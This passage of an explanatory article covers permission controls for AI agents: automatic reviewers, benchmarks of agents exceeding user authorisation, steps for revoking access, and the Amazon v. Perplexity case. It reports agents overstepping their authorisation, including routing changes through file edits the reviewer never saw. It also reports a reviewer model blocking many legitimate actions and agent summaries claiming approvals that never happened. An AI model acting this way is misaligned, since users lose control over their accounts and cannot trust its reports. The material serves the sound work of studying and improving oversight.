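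Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't risking their own code. Even so, the gap is so large that automatic review is very probably better than a bored user at stopping obviously dangerous commands.

An earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached at Anthropic. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. In one case, a user had asked Claude to "clean up" some proposed code changes, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code.

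OpenAI's reviewer for Codex decides whether an agent may take actions outside its sandbox, a restricted area in which it can act freely. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions that Trębacz and colleagues describe, 720 needed to leave the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven, and only three of the refusals ended with a question to the user. It also refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers had misled the reviewer and that it isn't a guarantee. Requests to operate a desktop app still go to the user rather than the reviewer, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation.

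### Limits that nobody stated

AmPermBench tests automatic review on requests that make the user's aim plain but may not settle which objects the agent may touch. Its 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, come from the running of computer systems. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to test Claude Code and found that 81.0% of the actions that went too far got through.

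More than a third of the changes never reached the reviewer, because the agent made them by editing files in the project. If the usual command for deleting an item wasn't available, the agent could often get the same result by editing the file that listed the item. Of the actions the reviewer did see, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions of three products. They then added the missing limits to each request, such as an instruction to delete only files belonging to a certain user and project, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

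| Product | Missed in the original runs | Missed on the repeat, limits unstated | Missed on the repeat, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 80% | 20% |

The first two columns differ because the reviewers don't always give the same answer twice. They also blocked fewer legitimate actions when the limits were stated.

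For 132 of the 143 actions that went too far, the limit wasn't in the request or anything the agent had read, so a person with the same information as the reviewer would also have had to guess. Stronger models didn't solve this. For Codex and Qwen Code, they missed slightly more than the usual reviewers. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give any verdict in the second stage, which the product treats as a block. In another test, the stronger model blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions, compared with 23 for the usual one.

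Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. In the original runs, 91 of 384 tasks ended with a change outside the limits. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits in the request, they proposed no such changes. The test didn't include an attacker, and a prompt injection can still lead an agent to ignore an instruction, as Hossen's experiment showed. The limits were also complete because they came from the benchmark's answer key, while a user's own version might leave something out.

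If the shop customer has two late orders, "Cancel the late order" is ambiguous. The agent and any reviewer can check the agent's actions against a more specific instruction, such as "Cancel only the coffee filters I ordered on Monday, and change nothing else."

Unlike a "never" rule in ordinary software, though, a reviewer doesn't always enforce a stated limit. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorized but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually because the effect looked small or reversible.

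These tests used coding agents, and there seems to be no comparable figure for overreach on websites. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* says that its browser agent uses the same kind of reviewer and compares each action with the user's request. The published results are for prompt injection. With all safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5. These results may not carry over to overreach, because an attacker's instruction usually conflicts with the user's request, while a helpful extra purchase may look like part of the task.

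### Which design to use

"Never" suits actions that the user can rule out for every task they will give the agent. It is the only one of the three rules that removes actions from the agent's reach, provided that software outside the model applies it. A customer who uses an agent to check deliveries, reorder supplies and deal with late parcels could set these rules:

| Rule | Shop actions |
|---|---|
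| Allow | View the order list, view a single order |
| Ask | Place an order, cancel an order, message a seller |
| Never | View saved addresses, saved cards or messages; change an address; add a card; change the password; connect an outside app |

The agent can no longer take seven of the 12 actions, and the customer has to decide on only three at a prompt. Customers who move house can still change the address themselves. These rules are more specific than Yan's four categories, so they take longer to set, and the browser or the shop has to be able to tell the actions apart. Many products don't offer rules this detailed. Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

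"Ask" works best for rare actions that matter enough for the user to read the details. Automatic review fits long jobs with many small steps that the user can undo, such as sorting hundreds of files, because hardly anyone would read a prompt for each step. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes themselves.

Approvals with boundaries are most useful for tasks that repeat. If the customer buys the same coffee filters every month, they could approve the product, the address and a maximum price once, and get a prompt only when an order falls outside those limits. ConLeash can't yet express a time limit such as "allow for today", so the approval would stay in force until the customer removed it.

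## Ending the access and checking what was done

A customer who used an agent to order coffee filters may not need the agent again for a month. Closing the chat ends the task but can leave several permissions active, because the site, the agent's software and the password manager each store their own.

| What may remain | Where | Does signing out end it? | Does a new password end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
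| Session cookie | The agent's browser, with a matching record at the site | Yes, for that browser | Often |
| "Always allow" setting | The agent's software | No | No |
| Saved login permission | The browser or password manager | No | Only until the user saves the new password |
| Connected app | The service's list of apps with access | No | Sometimes |
| Forwarding address | The mailbox settings | No | No |

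When the customer signs out of the shop, the browser sends a request for the site to delete its record of the session, and the cookie stops working once that record is gone. Clearing the browser's cookies removes only that browser's copy, so anyone with another copy can use it until the site's record expires. Signing out on a laptop leaves the agent signed in if it works in a remote browser, because that browser has its own session.

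A connected app uses its own token instead of the customer's cookie. The shop issues that token when someone approves the consent screen, and checks it against a separate record. If the agent connected a price-tracking app in March, the app could still be reading the order list in July, however often the customer had signed out.

A forwarding rule works without a session or token because the mail server copies each new message to the outside address as it arrives. Those copies can include password-reset links for the shop.

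The effects of changing a password are harder to predict. Google signs users out on most devices, but its help page lists exceptions, including devices used to verify sign-ins and some devices with connected apps. Google's developer documentation lists a password change as a reason a refresh token might stop working, but only for tokens that cover Gmail. An app with access only to the user's Drive files could therefore keep that access. Other services have their own rules, so removing each app by hand is safer.

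### The order of revocation

Suppose the customer finds an app or a forwarding address they don't recognize. The order of the clean-up matters because some permissions can restore others:

1. Stop the agent, including any scheduled tasks, and save its work log. A running agent could undo the customer's changes.
2. Remove its "Always allow" settings and its permission to use saved logins, so that it can't start a new session.
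3. Sign out every device from the security pages of the mailbox and the shop. Then sign in again from a browser the agent doesn't use.
4. In the mailbox, remove unfamiliar forwarding addresses, delegates, recovery addresses and connected apps. Check the filters too, since a filter can forward only the shop's messages.
5. Change the mailbox password, then the shop password. In the opposite order, someone with access to the mailbox could reset the shop password again.
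6. In the shop, disconnect unfamiliar apps and check the saved addresses, the cards and any orders that haven't left the warehouse.

On sites with no button for signing out every device, changing the password may be the only way to end other sessions. Disconnecting an app may not end its access immediately. The service can cancel the refresh token at once, but some APIs accept an access token until it expires, perhaps an hour later, without checking whether the user has disconnected the app.

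After an ordinary task with nothing suspicious, the first three steps and a check of the connected apps are probably enough. If a password manager filled in the login, the agent never had the password, so there is little reason to change it.

### Matching the records

To find out what the agent did, the customer can compare three records. An invented morning at the shop might produce these:

| Time | Password manager | Agent's work log | Shop's log |
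|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Customer approved the login | Sign-in succeeded | Sign-in |
| 10:05 | – | Clicked "Place order" | Order placed, $24 |
| 10:31 | – | – | Delivery address changed |

The password manager can record who asked for a login and when the user approved it, but not what happens afterwards. The work log shows what the agent tried to do. It is more reliable if the program that carries out the commands writes it, and more useful if it includes screenshots. The shop's log is the best evidence of what happened in the account.

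None of the three explains the address change at 10:31. The customer may have made the change and forgotten, the agent's log may be incomplete, or someone else may have a copy of the cookie. If the agent works in the customer's own browser, its requests also come from the customer's internet address. A separate browser profile helps a little, because some sites list its session separately.

The law firm Cooley's article *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that Amazon couldn't distinguish the activity of Perplexity's Comet browser from a person's. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, for example in the user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser. But the sender writes that line, so an agent can present itself as an ordinary browser.

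Even if a site could recognize an agent, its logs might not show what led the agent to act. Jones and colleagues warn that audit logs fail to capture evidence of manipulation. If a prompt injection in a product review led the agent to place an order, the screenshots in the agent's work log might show the review, but the shop's log wouldn't.

The agent's closing summary is the least reliable of these sources. The model writes it from whatever remains in its context, and in Hossen's experiment agents sometimes reported approvals that had never gone through. A customer who reads "I ordered one pack of filters" should check the order page.

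### Separate identities for agents

A site could keep a better log if each agent had its own identity. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four things that "identity" could refer to: the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the particular copy that is running, and the authority a person has delegated to it. A useful log entry would name the running copy and the authority the shop's customer granted it. The model's name wouldn't help the customer much, since thousands of copies may be running at once.

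Token exchange can already produce a token that identifies both the user and the agent. A grant for a single task would add a task identifier and expire when the task ends. The user could then cancel that grant without signing out of their own browser or disconnecting other agents, and could search the log for every action taken under it.

Ending access and checking what was done are harder when agents pass work to other agents. Otsuka and colleagues hold that each step must narrow the permissions. OAuth handles one step well, but they find no widely deployed standard for verifying a whole chain. They also point out that a credential that establishes what an agent is doesn't guarantee what it will do, since the same model can respond differently to the same input.

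### Amazon v. Perplexity

Sites may also refuse agents that their customers have approved. The Assistant in Perplexity's Comet can shop in the user's Amazon account. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reports that Amazon sent Perplexity a letter in late 2025 asking it to stop using the agent to buy goods there. Amazon sued in November.

Amazon argued that a customer's permission wasn't enough. Its terms limited agents to the public parts of the site, and it had told Perplexity to stay out. According to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), Amazon called the conduct a trespass using "code rather than a lockpick" and said Comet degraded the shopping experience. Perplexity called Amazon's legal threat bullying and a danger to user choice.

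Perplexity and Amazon also disagreed about what the Assistant is. Perplexity compared it to the Safari browser filling in an address at checkout (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Amazon replied that an agent does much more than display pages, and that Perplexity itself had likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper.

On 9 March 2026, a federal district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that because Amazon hadn't authorized Perplexity's access, it didn't matter whether its customers had. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court,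 paused the order on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect, so it never kept Comet off the site.

The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on 4 August. Amazon had relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal hacking law that applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The judges found that the Assistant is a tool and that the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers. Comet takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site, but only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

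The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision as the right reading of the law and the technology. According to MLex (2026), Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the decision weakened site owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive" agents and that owners are best placed to guard against such agents' mistakes. The court denied the request on 10 September, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

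The judges found that Perplexity probably wasn't the party accessing Amazon's computers, so they did not need to decide whose permission Perplexity would have required. They therefore did not hold that a customer's permission overrides Amazon's refusal. They were also assessing only who was likely to win, based on the evidence so far. Cooley notes that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker's servers contact the site directly. This could matter for agents that work in a remote browser.

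Amazon can also still enforce its terms against its own customers. The court preserved that right in a footnote, which the law professor Eric Goldman quotes in his comments in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). 1Password suggests checking the latest Amazon order as a first task for Claude. If Amazon's terms still limit agents to public pages, that task would seem to need Amazon's agreement as well as the customer's.

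Amazon had earlier relied on hacking law, but in September it invoked its contract with customers. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon had blocked Muse after asking Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant. A popup told customers that the agent's continued access violated the conditions they had agreed to.

Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports Amazon's complaints that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords. On 21 September Amazon also filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. That case continues, and new evidence about how Comet works could change the outcome, since the August ruling depended so heavily on that.

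### Who answers for an unwanted action

If the customer asks for coffee filters and the agent buys the $900 television, *Amazon v. Perplexity* doesn't settle who should bear the cost. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including tort claims, which cover harm that one party causes another. They described the Assistant as a tool only to decide who "accesses" a computer, so that description doesn't establish that the user is responsible for the purchase.

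In April 2026 Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. They note that the EU's AI Act classifies risks but doesn't assign responsibility when an agent acts outside its mandate. A dispute over the television would therefore fall under ordinary contract, consumer and product law, and the result could vary by country. The customer would have a stronger case with a written instruction setting a $30 limit and a work log showing that the agent exceeded it. Returning the television within the shop's normal return period would probably be easier than either side proving its case.

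The ruling may also increase the legal risk to users. Goldman asks whether Amazon could sue its customers instead if the user is the one accessing the site. The judges were uneasy about a theory that might make ordinary users of agents criminally liable. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* cites a similar warning from the Supreme Court in *Van Buren v. United States* that treating every breach of a site's terms as hacking would criminalize a huge amount of everyday computer use. A criminal case over a coffee order therefore seems very unlikely, but a closed account or a contract claim is easier to imagine.

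### A limited right to use an agent

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes that account holders should have the right to decide whether an agent may use their accounts. They could authorize an automated proxy to do what they can already do there themselves, but nothing beyond their own permissions. The agent would act as the user's representative, and the user could revoke the authorization at any time.

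Their economic model compares three arrangements. If platforms decide which agents get access, they can protect their systems, but they can also block an agent after its maker and users have invested in making it work. Makers and users expect this, so they invest too little. If users decide, makers invest too little in safety, because some of the harm falls on the platform and other people. Under the third arrangement, certified delegation, a platform could block any agent that failed requirements such as explicit authorization, revocability, auditability and limits on how fast it sends requests, but couldn't refuse an agent that met them merely for being automated.

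In Zhang and Xu's simulations, certification lost less of the potential benefit than either extreme. Because the simulations use illustrative values, they support the reasoning behind the proposal more than any estimate of how much it would help in a real dispute. Whether certification would work also depends on who sets the standard. A platform that wrote the requirements could make them too costly for rivals to meet, while a lax certifier would leave the platform with the risks of full user control.

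Under the proposal, Amazon would still have grounds to refuse some agents. An agent that hid its identity would be hard to audit, and one that ignored a customer's decision to revoke its access would lose its protection. Amazon's objection that agents bypass its personalized shopping pages would be weaker, since a certified agent could bypass them and still meet every requirement.
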